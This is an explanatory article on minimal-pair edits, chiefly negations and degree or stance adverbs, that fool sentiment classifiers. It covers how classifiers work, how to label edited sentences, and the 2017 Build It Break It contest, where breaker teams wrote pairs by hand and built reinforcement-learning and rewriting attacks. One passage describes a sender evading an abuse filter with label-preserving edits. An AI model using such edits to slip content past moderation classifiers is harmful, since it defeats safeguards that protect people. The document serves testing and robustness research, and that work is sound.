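# Negation and adverb edits that fool sentiment classifiers: testing, attack and defence

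## How sentiment classifiers work and how a small edit can fool them

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels the opinion expressed in a text as positive or negative, or in some systems neutral. This label is called the text's polarity. Sentiment classifiers are typically used to summarise product reviews, sort survey answers and filter hostile messages. A classifier is right when its answer matches the true label, which is the polarity that competent human readers would give the text.

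A classifier that does well on ordinary reviews may still fail after a tiny change. One film review praised "a remarkably convincing examination of heroism". Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (*Breaking NLP*) changed "convincing" to "unconvincing" for a 2017 contest to break sentiment systems. The edit turns praise into criticism, yet four of the six competing systems mislabelled the new sentence. The two versions are a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ by one small, deliberate edit. Why such an edit works depends on how the classifier turns words into a label.

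### From words to a label

The simplest classifiers use a list of opinion words that people have scored, and add up the scores of the words they find in a text. Intuition is a poor guide to which words belong on the list. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two computer science graduate students to list words typical of positive and negative film reviews. The students' lists labelled 58% and 64% of reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

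Later lists were longer and came with rules for context. For *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 to +4, and kept about 7,500. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. For negation, the program checks the three words before each opinion word. Hutto and Gilbert found that this catches nearly 90% of the cases where negation flips the polarity. It would miss "I don't think this is a good film", where "don't" is five words before "good". The program in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) searches further back, skipping certain kinds of word until it reaches a negator. It then moves the score four points towards the opposite polarity, so "good", at +3, becomes −1 in "not good". This rule applies to every word in the dictionary, including in combinations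 nobody has written before.

Other classifiers learn their scores from labelled examples. Many of them represent a text *x* by counts of its features, which may be single words or short word sequences, and compute a weighted sum:

score(*x*) = *b* + *w*₁*n*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*n*₂(*x*) + …

Here *n*ᵢ(*x*) is the number of times feature *i* occurs in the text (or 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't), *w*ᵢ is the weight learned for that feature, and *b* is a constant. A score above zero means "positive". With learned weights, Pang and colleagues reached 82.9% accuracy on the same film reviews.

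A simple example shows how adding up word weights can mishandle negation. Suppose "good" has weight +2, "not" has weight −0.5, and everything else, including *b*, is zero. Then "not good" scores 2 − 0.5 = +1.5, and the classifier labels it positive. Changing the weight of "not" to −3 would make "not good" negative, but it would also make "not bad" score three points lower than "bad", when it should score higher. No single weight can work, because "not" has to lower the score next to "good" and raise it next to "bad".

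Adding a feature for the word pair "not good" fixes the error only when the two words are adjacent. If the pair has a weight of −3, "not good" scores 2 − 0.5 − 3 = −1.5, which is correctly negative. But "not a very good film" contains the pairs "not a", "a very", "very good" and "good film", so the new feature doesn't apply, the score returns to +1.5, and the label is wrong again. Taboada and colleagues criticise real systems because two-word phrases miss negation that acts from a distance, and because a classifier with separate features for "good" and "not good" treats them as unrelated and so needs enough examples of each.

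The measured benefit of word pairs was small. When Pang and colleagues added them, their best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 82.7%. They also tried tagging every word between a negator and the next punctuation mark, which made almost no difference. Whole reviews contain so many other clues that a classifier can label most of them correctly even if it handles "not" crudely, so overall accuracy barely reflects the weakness. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) tested negation more directly in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They trained a classifier on word pairs that labelled 83.1% of sentences correctly, but when given 21 positive sentences and their negations, it correctly reversed its label for only four (19%).

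### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks replace counts with vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Words with similar uses can have opposite sentiments. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) started from vectors that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of news. In these vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", and the neighbours of "n't" included "ireland". After further training on film reviews, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "terrible", and the nearest neighbours of "n't" were "not" and "never".

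A convolutional network slides filters along the sentence. Each filter in Kim's network covers a window of three, four or five words and produces a number for every position. The network keeps only the largest number from each filter, and a final layer turns these 300 numbers into a label. The best version got 88.1% of test sentences right. "Not a very good" fits inside a four-word window, so a filter can learn to respond to it. In "I would not go so far as to call this a good film", no window contains both "not" and "good", so the final layer has to add up separate evidence from the two words, much as the toy classifier did.

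A recurrent network processes the words in order and carries a memory forward from one to the next, so an early "not" can change the effect of a later "good". The usual design is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which learns what to store and what to discard. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) took phrases such as "isn't a bad film", estimated how much the whole phrase contributed to an LSTM's prediction, and subtracted the contributions of the negator and of the negated words. Nothing would remain if the classifier only added up the contributions of its parts, but the LSTM left a remainder, and the paper concludes that the network had learned a negation mechanism.

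A classifier that has a mechanism for handling negation can still get it wrong. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) put negators in front of words that an LSTM already treated as positive. The network labelled 60% of these two-word phrases negative, 26% neutral and 14% positive. These were about the simplest negations possible, with nothing between the negator and its target.

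Transformers drop both the fixed window and the word-by-word memory. In each layer, the network recomputes every word's vector by mixing in information from the other words in the text, so "not" can affect "good" however many words separate them. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text by predicting hidden words. A developer then fine-tunes it by adding a small output layer and continuing training on labelled reviews. RoBERTa, from 2019, keeps BERT's design but trains longer and on more text. The architecture lets a model handle distant negation, but fine-tuning rewards only correct labels, and a model can often predict those from other words in the review.

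A large language model can classify sentiment without any fine-tuning. The user gives it a review with an instruction, such as a request to label it positive or negative, and takes the label from the model's reply. The reply depends on the instruction as well as the review, so a test measures the model and the prompt together.

### Over-stable and over-sensitive classifiers

Replacing "convincing" with "unconvincing" is a label-changing edit because it reverses the true label, so the classifier's prediction should change too. Replacing "film" with "movie" is normally a label-preserving edit, so the prediction should stay the same. A classifier can fail by keeping its prediction after the first kind of edit or by changing it after the second.

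*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives precise definitions. Here, *f*(*x*) is the classifier's label for a text *x*, *O*(*x*) is the true label, and *x*′ is the edited text. Suppose the classifier labels the original correctly, so *f*(*x*) = *O*(*x*).

- The classifier is **over-stable** on the edit if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) while *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*). It kept its answer when it should have changed it.
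- The classifier is **over-sensitive** to the edit if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) while *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*). It changed its answer when it should have kept it.

Chen and colleagues call texts that expose these errors "obstinate" and "fickle" adversarial examples respectively. The condition that the original answer was right matters because an unchanged answer can otherwise become correct by luck. This happens if a classifier with two labels wrongly calls a positive review negative, somebody edits the review into a negative one, and the classifier gives the same label again.

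The definitions also depend on which edits count. Chen and colleagues specify the permitted changes in advance, such as swapping any word for a listed synonym, and a classifier that withstands all of them may still fail on an edit outside that set. Using listed synonyms also does not guarantee that the true label stays the same. Chen and colleagues give the example of "race" in "the whole race of human kind", which a synonym list may turn into "competition".

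Most research uses the term "adversarial example" only for label-preserving edits that change the prediction, that is, for over-sensitivity. Most negation tests check for over-stability. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a classifier resists adversarial examples without having tested whether adding "not" changes its prediction. A program that labels every text positive is useless, but it is never over-sensitive because no edit changes its prediction. The two errors need separate scores, especially because training against over-sensitivity can make over-stability worse.

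Over-sensitivity often comes from words that happen to predict the label in the training data. Taboada and colleagues describe a film-review classifier with 85.1% accuracy that counted "2", "video" and "tv" as signs of a bad review, presumably because sequels and adaptations tend to disappoint. Adding "I watched it on video" to a favourable review would lower its score without changing the opinion.

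### The usual test data

Much of the material for these tests comes from two collections of film reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher and colleagues published in 2013, contains 11,855 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, split the sentences into 215,154 distinct phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a scale from very negative to very positive. Researchers often use a two-label version that leaves out neutral sentences, with 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. The phrase ratings are unusually helpful for studying negation because a classifier can learn from separate labels for a phrase and for the longer phrase that negates it.

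The IMDb collection has longer texts and coarser labels. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, gathered 50,000 reviews, at most 30 per film, and split them equally between training and testing. No film appears in both halves, so a classifier can't improve its test score by memorising that a certain character's name goes with bad reviews. The labels come from the reviewers' own ratings. Reviews rated 4 out of 10 or lower are negative, those rated 7 or higher are positive, and those in between were left out. A classifier based on simple word counts already reaches about 88% accuracy.

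The effect of an edit depends on the dataset. One inserted "not" may reverse the sentiment of a Treebank sentence, whereas a full IMDb review usually has enough other sentences to keep its true label the same. In both datasets, a classifier with only positive and negative labels has no correct answer if an edit turns enthusiasm into indifference.

### Who makes such edits

Testers make these edits, as Mahler and colleagues did, to find out what a classifier has failed to learn. They can use either kind of edit and can choose unusual constructions.

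Pang and colleagues suggested that sentiment classifiers could help to discard "flames", or abusive messages. A sender trying to get past such a filter would look for a label-preserving edit to which it is over-sensitive, one that keeps the message insulting but stops the filter from labelling it negative. The sender needs only one such edit, so a low average error rate gives the filter's operator little assurance.

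Text can be hard to classify even when the writer isn't trying to fool anyone. Pang and colleagues noticed that film reviewers like to build up expectations and then dash them, praising the plot and the cast for several sentences before concluding that the film "can't hold up". A classifier that counts words gives the praise far too much weight. Negation also causes errors in everyday text. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) sorted the errors made by classifiers of its day and found that 97 involved negation, 68 involved comparisons and 58 involved sarcasm or irony. Many negations do not affect the opinion. In "I had not heard of the director, but the film is wonderful", the word "wonderful" lies outside the negation scope, the part of the sentence whose meaning "not" affects. The paper's results suggest that classifiers learn to ignore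 most negations. Ignoring the negation gives the right answer in this example but the wrong one for "It was not good."

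## What negation and adverbs should do to the label

A tester who adds "not" to a review has to know the new true label before looking at the classifier's answer. Readers don't always take "not" to reverse a word's sentiment. "Not good" is a complaint, but "not excellent" can be mild praise, and "not terrible" is hard to label. Researchers have tested two simple rules for predicting these judgements against people's ratings.

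### Reversing the sign or shifting the score

Sign reversal multiplies the score of the negated word by −1. The alternative is the four-point shift that Taboada and colleagues use, on a scale from −5 to +5. For a word *w* with score *s*(*w*):

- reversal: *s*(not *w*) = −*s*(*w*)
- shift: *s*(not *w*) = *s*(*w*) − 4 for a positive word, and *s*(*w*) + 4 for a negative one

| Phrase | Score of the word alone | Reversal | Shift by 4 |
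|---|---|---|---|
| not good | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| not excellent | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| not terrible | −5 | +5 | −1 |
| not bad | −3 | +3 | +1 |
| not acceptable | +1 | −1 | −3 |

Both rules make "not good" negative, but they give opposite signs to "not excellent" and "not terrible". Taboada and colleagues prefer the shift in both cases. Reversal would score "not excellent" at −5, the same as "atrocious" and lower than "not good". It would also make "not terrible" as positive as "excellent".

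The shift also has an awkward consequence, which is that negating weaker praise gives a harsher result. That seems right for "not acceptable", but it often fails for other weak words. Taboada and colleagues paid online workers to say which was stronger, a negated positive word or a plain negative one. The shift accounted for 45.2% of the judgements and reversal for 33.4%. Pairs of workers agreed only 51.2% of the time, so there was no clear standard for judging either rule. Both rules also overrate negated criticism. When the workers compared phrases like "not bad" with plain positive words, they ranked the negated phrase higher only about 5% of the time.

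### How people rate negated phrases

In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014) tested the rules on sentences from real reviews. They took 2,261 cases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank in which people had rated a phrase both with and without a negator such as "not", "never" or "didn't". They used 1,845 cases to choose the size of the shift and the other 416 to measure the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guessing was off by 0.280, reversal by 0.148 and the shift by 0.145. An error of 0.148 is about three and a half steps on the raters' 25-point scale, enough to move many phrases between negative and neutral.

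Giving each negator its own shift, with different values for positive and negative phrases, reduced the error to 0.139. A neural network that also used the words in the negated phrase reduced it to 0.110. The correct label therefore depends on which negator is used and on the phrase that follows it.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, measured these differences word by word. They collected 1,621 common positive and negative words, and 1,586 phrases that combine such a word with a negator, a modal verb such as "might", or a degree adverb such as "very" or "slightly", which strengthens or weakens the word it modifies. They showed people four terms at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative, instead of asking for scores. Ten people answered each question. A term's score is the share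 of times people chose it as most positive minus the share of times they chose it as most negative, and ranges from −1 to 1. Scores from one half of the answers correlated at 0.98 with scores from the other half. The smallest difference people could reliably notice was 0.069.

| Modifier | Average change to positive words | Average change to negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Negators | −0.926 | +0.791 |
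| Modal verbs | −0.317 | +0.238 |
| Degree adverbs | 0.201, up or down | 0.166, up or down |

Negators lowered the score in 264 of the 265 phrases with a positive word. The exception was "never better", which scored 0.666, while "better" alone scored 0.486. "Never good" scored −0.542, almost the exact reverse of "good" at 0.556. Yet "never easy" was close to neutral at −0.112, although "easy" scores slightly higher than "good". On average, "will not be" lowered positive words by 1.066, "may not" by 0.758 and "never" by 0.650.

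Experiments on single phrases help explain why negated words often end up near the middle. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024), 78 people read phrases such as "not good" one word at a time and used a mouse to place each phrase on a scale between two opposites. Negation moved the ratings towards the opposite adjective but never all the way, and ratings of negated phrases varied more. Feedback during the experiment penalised some extreme answers, which might have produced this result, but 55 other people showed the same pattern without the feedback.

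Not every negated adjective leaves a middle ground between the adjective and its opposite. A listener may take coffee that is "not hot" to be neither hot nor cold (Fraenkel and Schul, 2008), but "not clean" implies "dirty", according to Alexandropoulou and Gotzner in *Negation, polarity and scale structure*. Strong adjectives leave the most middle ground when negated. *Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics* explains that "not stunning" strictly means only "something less than stunning", so "not excellent" is a poor choice for a test that expects a negative label.

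Readers can also infer more than the strict meaning. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* describes how "John is not kind" can convey that John is rather mean, and how the speaker can cancel this by adding "But he is not mean either." A tester should therefore label the whole text, not just the edited phrase. Ruytenbeek, Verheyen and Spector (2017) found in two experiments, reported in *Asymmetric inference towards the antonym*, that the inference to the opposite differs in strength between negated positive and negated negative adjectives, and differs more for pairs formed by a prefix, so "not happy" and "not unhappy" need separate judgements.

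### What the negation applies to

In most of those phrases, the negator is close to the opinion word, but in a full sentence the tester first has to find the negation scope. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes negation of a whole clause from negation of only part of it, and negation of a verb from negation elsewhere in the sentence.

The simplest way to negate a sentence is to negate the verb. "The film works" becomes "The film doesn't work", and the label reverses. A negated sentence can be ambiguous if it also contains a word such as "every" or "all". "All the jokes aren't funny" may mean that none are, or only that some fall flat. Attali et al. (2026) studied such sentences, including "Every vote doesn't count", and found that listeners favour the reading that is more likely to be true, so a tester can't label them from grammar alone.

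Negation can also sit in a different clause from the opinion. In "I don't think it is good", the negator belongs to "think", but readers understand that the writer thinks the film is not good. Linguists call this negation raising. In its usual setting, Taboada and colleagues' program misses this kind of negation because its backward search stops at "it". Not every verb works this way. "I didn't say it was good" leaves open whether the writer thinks it was good. Similarly, "She didn't promise to help him", an example from Truong and colleagues, does not mean that she promised not to help.

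A prefix can build negation into a word, as in "unconvincing", which leaves less middle ground than "not convincing". Adding "not" doesn't fully undo the prefix. Truong and colleagues note that "not unattractive" suggests looks somewhere above the middle, which is weaker than "attractive". A prefix can also mislead, since "valuable" and "invaluable" are both praise and swapping them preserves the label. Some negations contain neither "not" nor a prefix, as in "The film lacks charm" or "Nobody gives a good performance".

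Other negations don't reverse the opinion word. "Not for the first time, the director has made a wonderful film" is still praise, because "not" applies only to "for the first time". "Not only the critics liked it" means that the critics liked it, but changing "only" to "even" reverses the label, because "Not even the critics liked it" means that they didn't. A writer can also negate a compliment because it is too weak. "The film isn't good, it's superb" is strongly positive, even though it contains "isn't good".

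### Degree adverbs

*Exploring Fine-Tuned Embeddings that Model Intensifiers for Emotion Analysis* (2019) reports Dragut and Fellbaum's finding that degree adverbs have no polarity of their own and only change the strength of the words they modify. Taboada and colleagues model them as percentage changes, where "very" adds 25% to a word's score and "slightly" removes 50%. If "good" scores 3, "very good" scores 3 × 1.25 = 3.75 and "slightly good" scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Neither adverb changes the sign of the score, so adding such an adverb to a plain opinion normally preserves the label.

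The ratings from Kiritchenko and Mohammad support this for most adverbs. Adding an adverb changed the sentiment too little to notice in 35% of the phrases with positive words and 37% of those with negative words. The direction can vary too. "Certainly" raised the score of "important" by about 0.21 but lowered that of "hope" by about 0.31. Only "highly" consistently and noticeably strengthened positive words. So it would be unfair to fail a classifier just because its positive score didn't rise after someone added an intensifier.

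A few degree adverbs act much like negators. "Less" lowered the sentiment of positive words by 0.835 on average, more than "never" did. Zhu and colleagues found that "barely" shifts sentiment about as much as ordinary negators do. Mohammad's survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) lists "hardly" with the negation words, whereas Taboada and colleagues treat it as an intensifier and found it very difficult to interpret without context. A tester who puts "barely", "hardly" or "less" in a list of adverbs that should not change the label will count some correct label changes as errors.

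### Stance adverbs, "too" and "enough"

Stance adverbs show the writer's judgement or doubt. The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2013) describes a scheme by Benamara and colleagues that separates adverbs of affirmation ("certainly") from adverbs of doubt ("maybe", "probably"). Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that "probably" consistently weakens positive words. But a writer who calls a film "probably good" still leans towards praise, so the label usually stays the same.

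A writer who calls a film "supposedly brilliant" attributes the praise to other people and hints at disagreeing with it. Taboada and colleagues faced a similar problem with conditionals, modal verbs and quotation marks, where an opinion word may not express the writer's own opinion. Their program ignores opinion words there, so "great" scores 0 in "This should have been a great movie", although most readers would hear disappointment. Testers should use "supposedly" only where the rest of the text makes the writer's view clear.

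"Too" means that something exceeds a standard, and "enough" means that it reaches one. "Too" can turn a virtue into a fault, as in "too clever" or "too sweet", and Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that it consistently lowered the scores of positive words. "Funny enough" is still mildly favourable, but "not funny enough" is a complaint. "Not too bad" is mild approval. Adding "enough" to "I can't recommend it" turns a rejection into warm praise, because "I can't recommend it enough" means that no recommendation would be strong enough.

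"Too" has other uses. In "It's funny too" it means "also", and in casual speech "That's too funny" is a compliment. Strohm and Klinger (2018) left "too" out of their list of strengthening words in *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations* because it more often served another purpose in the tweets they sampled. An automatic edit that inserts or deletes every "too" would mix these uses together.

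### Where the adverb stands

Moving an adverb can change the meaning without adding or removing a word. In "really not good", "really" strengthens the whole complaint. In "not really good", the negator applies to "really good", which leaves open that the film is fairly good. With the 15% that Taboada and colleagues assign to "really", the shift rule captures the difference:

- really not good: (3 − 4) × 1.15 = −1.15
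- not really good: 3 × 1.15 − 4 = −0.55

Plain sign reversal gives −3.45 for both phrases, since the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Taboada and colleagues mention a possible repair in which the negator also turns a strengthening adverb into a weakening one, so "not really good" would score 3 × 0.85 × −1 = −2.55. Both phrases are negative under every version, so this change of order preserves the label for a two-label classifier, even though it softens the criticism.

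Moving "just" can reverse the label. "It's just not acceptable" is an emphatic complaint, but "It's not just acceptable" implies that the thing is better than acceptable. "Only" limits the claim to whatever it modifies. "Only the acting is good" implies that the rest of the film is bad, while "The acting is only good" means that the acting is good but not great. Some positions are ambiguous in writing. "The film is just good" may mean "simply good" or "no better than good", and a speaker would show which by tone.

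Adverbs don't always come before the words they modify. Strohm and Klinger got their best results from a rule that looked at the two words after each modifier. The rule scored 92.7 for strengthening adverbs and 90.7 for negators, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and where 100 is perfect. It scored only 80.0 for weakening adverbs, which more often follow their target, as in "I liked it a little". A script that looks only to the right of the adverb will miss the target in such sentences.

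### Labelling an edited sentence

Existing labels need checking too. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* collected 1,113 sentences that all four of its classifiers got wrong, and its annotation showed that about a quarter of them (277) were mislabelled. The following procedure reduces the risk of blaming a classifier for a labelling error.

1. Decide whose opinion counts, what it is about, and which labels the classifier can give. Praise for one actor need not be praise for the film.

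2. Read the original sentence without looking at its recorded label. If the recorded label turns out to be wrong, correct it or drop the pair.

3. Rewrite the edited sentence so that the negation scope is explicit. "I don't think it is good" becomes "I think it is not good". If two different rewrites seem natural, change the wording or discard the sentence.

4. Check what the edited sentence commits the writer to. Truong and colleagues use three tests for whether one statement follows from another: denying it should be impossible, doubting it should sound unnatural, and repeating it should sound redundant. Two annotators who used these tests reached an agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The tests settle only the strict meaning. "The film is not good, but it's not bad either" makes sense, so "not good" does not strictly imply "bad", even though readers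 usually take it as criticism.

5. Show the edited text to several people who haven't seen the original or the classifier's answer. Mazzarella and Gotzner, whose data *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication* reuses, asked 140 people whether a speaker who said "not happy" meant happy or sad, on a seven-point scale. A similar question works for reviews, with "can't tell" as an extra option. Weak opinions need more readers: in the study by Taboada and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed 98.2% of the time on the strongest words but 60.1% on the weakest.

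6. If the readers clearly agree on positive or negative, use that label and compare it with the original's to see whether the edit was label-changing or label-preserving. Mark the text neutral if they agree that the writer takes no side. Settle in advance how to treat a mixture of praise and criticism, because published datasets are inconsistent: of the 185 mixed sentences in the collection of shared errors, only 45% had a neutral label. If the classifier has no neutral label, leave neutral texts out of the test. Discard any text on which the readers remain split, or whose meaning depends on a tone of voice that the page can't show.

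## Hand-written test pairs and the 2017 Build It Break It contest

Once testers can settle the true label of an edited sentence, they can write minimal pairs by hand and test a classifier on them. The 2017 contest *Build It Break It, The Language Edition* tried this on six sentiment classifiers. Teams of "builders" entered the classifiers, and teams of "breakers" edited film-review sentences to fool them. All six classifiers predate BERT, so their scores are out of date, but testers still face the same difficulties in writing pairs and counting failures.

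### Why ordinary tests overlook negation

The idea for the contest came out of a panel discussion at a 2016 workshop. According to the organisers' contest page, *Build It, Break It* (UMIACS, a University of Maryland computing institute), the moderator, Chris Dyer, claimed he could construct a failing example for any model built without linguistic knowledge, and most of the panel agreed. The organisers took the format from a computer security contest that Maryland staff had launched in 2014, according to UMIACS's *Daumé Co-Organizes Natural Language Processing Contest*. The format later inspired WMT's *Challenge Sets Subtask*, in which participants write hard examples for programs that score machine translations.

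Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) set out the organisers' case for the contest in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. Developers usually train and test a classifier on separate samples of text from the same source, and count every error equally. A construction that is rare in that source has little effect on the training or test score, so a classifier can mishandle it and still score well. Their example is negation. If it decides the label in three of every 100 sentences, a classifier that gets only those three wrong still scores 97%. Studying the errors may not help either, because a sample of ordinary text may contain few examples of the construction.

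Ordinary accuracy can still be a reasonable measure for a company that sorts thousands of similar reviews and cares only about the average, but the company can't use that figure to claim that its classifier handles negation. Ettinger and colleagues add that people will try to break any released system for fun and won't limit themselves to common sentences.

### How the contest worked

In the building phase, teams received the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and could train their classifiers on it or on any other data. They then ran the classifiers on 500 new sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

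In the breaking phase, the breakers saw those predictions, received roughly 500 further sentences and had a week to make test pairs from them. Each pair had to consist of an original sentence and a slightly edited version. The edit could change or preserve the true label, and the breakers labelled both sentences. In the final phase, the organisers shuffled all the sentences together and the builders ran their classifiers on them.

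A pair "broke" a classifier if the classifier labelled exactly one of the two sentences correctly. The organisers also wanted each edit to be specific enough to explain the failure. UMIACS told breakers they should know what they could conclude about the classifier if it handled one sentence and not the other. Replacing "horrible" with "wonderful" in "Every actor in this movie is horrible" makes a valid but weak pair, because even a crude classifier would get both right. Changing "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" is more interesting, because a classifier might treat "mad" as a negative word.

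A two-label classifier breaks on a label-changing pair when it gives both sentences the same label, and on a label-preserving pair when it gives them different labels. Getting both sentences wrong doesn't count as a break, so a low break rate does not always mean the classifier is accurate.

A parallel task on answering questions about a sentence attracted no outside builders, and Ettinger and colleagues concentrate on the sentiment results.

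### The six classifiers

Only three of the six classifiers came from contestants. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University built one of them to be as simple as possible. It used the 100,000 most frequent single words and word pairs in the training data (Cho, 2017, *Strawman*). It turned each into a vector, averaged the vectors for the sentence, and passed the result through a small neural network. The classifier averaged the outputs of five such networks, which differed only in their random starting values. Each took 10 to 20 minutes to train on a laptop.

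A team from the University of Melbourne entered two convolutional networks based on Kim's design. They trained one on whole sentences and the other on the Treebank's separately labelled phrases.

The organisers added three more classifiers for comparison:

- a linear classifier that used sequences of up to three words (a "bag of n-grams")
- the Dynamic Convolutional Neural Network, or DCNN, from the University of Oxford
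- the tree-based network that Socher and colleagues had published with the Treebank, which combines words according to the sentence's grammatical structure

Cho expected Strawman to fail in some cases because replacing one word could produce a word pair that wasn't in its vocabulary, and because it could only treat an expression longer than two words as a mixture of smaller pieces.

### Ohio State's 99 pairs

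Mahler and colleagues at Ohio State University wrote 99 pairs using four kinds of edit: changes to grammar or word form, to meaning, to what a sentence implies in conversation (pragmatics), and to facts that a reader needs to know about the world. The examples below are from those the team singled out as especially effective. A plus or minus sign shows the team's label for each sentence.

| Kind of edit | Original | Edited version | Classifiers that mislabelled the edited version |
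|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "has not quite brought it off" (−) | "has quite brought it off" (+) | 4 of 6 |
| Grammar | "made me laugh harder than any movie" (+) | "made me laugh less than any movie" (−) | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning | "just too dumb to make the grade" (−) | "just dumb enough to make the grade" (+) | 5 of 6 |
| Meaning | "they took every cliche" (−) | "they avoided every cliche" (+) | 6 of 6 |
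| Pragmatics | "Russell is terrific" (+) | "Russell is 'terrific'" (−) | 6 of 6 |
| Pragmatics | "I think it's a sweet film" (+) | "I think it's a film" (−) | 5 of 6 |
| World knowledge | "light as a feather" (+) | "light as a brick" (−) | 5 of 6 |
| World knowledge | "An inspiring story for teens and up" (+) | "An inspiring story for racists" (−) | 6 of 6 |

On average, Ohio State's pairs broke a classifier 72.6% of the time. The pragmatic edits had the highest break rate and the world-knowledge edits the lowest. Some pragmatic edits are hard because the edited sentence contains no negative word. For example, "I think it's a film" is negative only because a reviewer who liked the film would have said so.

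Mahler and colleagues submitted two pairs that relied on quotation marks, like those around "terrific", and both broke all six classifiers. Strawman could not have learned what such marks mean, because Cho had deleted them from the training text. Its failure may therefore be due more to how the text was prepared than to how the classifier was designed, so a tester should check what a system discards before attributing an error to the model.

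Four pairs broke none of the classifiers. In three of them, the team thought the edit left a negative sentence negative:

- "This is one of the worst movies of the year" became "This is not one of the worst movies of the year".
- "Big on slogans, but low on personality" became "Low on personality, but big on slogans".
- A complaint that a film was unlike *Raiders of the Lost Ark* received a new wording but kept the remark that it "wants so desperately to be" that film.

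The fourth edit turned a recommendation into a warning by removing the aside "you really should see it" from a sentence saying that the less you know about the film beforehand, the better.

Mahler and colleagues regretted including these pairs. All the edited sentences still contained strong negative clues, so a classifier could get them right without understanding the edit. For example, a classifier passes the "worst movies" pair whether it ignores "not" or understands that "not one of the worst" is faint praise at best.

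None of the team's 12 label-preserving pairs broke more than half of the classifiers. The other 87 pairs were label-changing, and 72 of them did break more than half. Among the less effective pairs, eight changed the meaning of a single word or expression and seven relied on world knowledge.

### Utrecht's stance adverbs

Ieva Staliūnaitė and Ben Bonfil of Utrecht University judged each sentence by asking whether the comment would make them watch the film and whether it would likely accompany a five-star rating. In *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (2017), they report that their largest group of errors involved words that express a judgement without being positive or negative in themselves, including modal verbs and adverbs such as "too", "enough", "hardly", "supposedly", "barely", "rarely" and "finally".

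One of Staliūnaitė and Bonfil's original sentences was "Munich is more measured and classy than Spielberg's action-adventures". Most of the classifiers correctly labelled it positive. Adding "hardly" before "more" made it negative, but only about half of the classifiers switched their label to negative. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil argue that "a little more" would state the same facts as "hardly more" but without the speaker's disapproval. They acknowledge that the pair tests more than the adverb. To recognise the edited sentence as a complaint, readers also need to know something about Spielberg's action films and assume that they are not especially measured or classy.

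Other edits changed the writer's commitment to an opinion. Replacing "is" with "could have been" made "Pride and Prejudice is a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation" a complaint, and almost all the classifiers missed it. They also had trouble when the team turned "An exceptional science fiction film" into a doubtful question.

In another pair, the team added two negators to turn the negative "It's harmless, sure, but it's also charmless" into the positive "It's not harmless, sure, but it's also not charmless." Many classifiers had difficulty with both sentences. The label depends on what comes after "but", where English speakers usually put the point that matters more to them. Ohio State used the same principle when it swapped the halves of a sentence joined by "but". The swap reversed the label without adding or removing any opinion word, and four of the six classifiers got the new version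 wrong.

All six classifiers failed on a scathing description followed by the grade "A+". Staliūnaitė and Bonfil suspected that the systems had filtered out such characters, much as Cho had removed the quotation marks.

### Automatic pairs from Melbourne and VTeX

The Melbourne builders also entered as breakers and tried to produce pairs automatically. In *BIBI System Description*, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program went through a sentence word by word, deleting or keeping each one. Its reward depended on how far the deletions shifted the error of Melbourne's own sentence-trained network, with a penalty for each word deleted. The program learned which words most affected that network.

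A separate step replaced the chosen words. It looked up synonyms in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and tested whether they pushed the network towards the wrong answer. It also looked for antonyms that the network wouldn't recognise, to change the true label without changing the prediction.

People then had to correct small grammatical errors and throw out garbled or ambiguous sentences, such as "I don't like this lovely movie". The team also dropped pairs that had fooled the network only narrowly. They ended up with 42 pairs from 521 starting sentences. Li and colleagues declined to call the method a success because it worked on so few sentences.

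VTeX, a company in Vilnius, used a network that rewrites sentences. Its team first trained the network to reproduce film-review sentences, then trained separate copies on positive, negative and mixed examples. They hoped the positive copy would make sentences more positive and the negative copy would make them more negative. Half of the output had missing words, and much of the rest was identical to the input. About 150 sentences had changed, and the team chose 100 of them by hand.

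### Scores and results

The organisers scored each breaker team with this formula:

score(*j*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ acc(*i*) × broken(*i*, *j*) / |*D*ⱼ|

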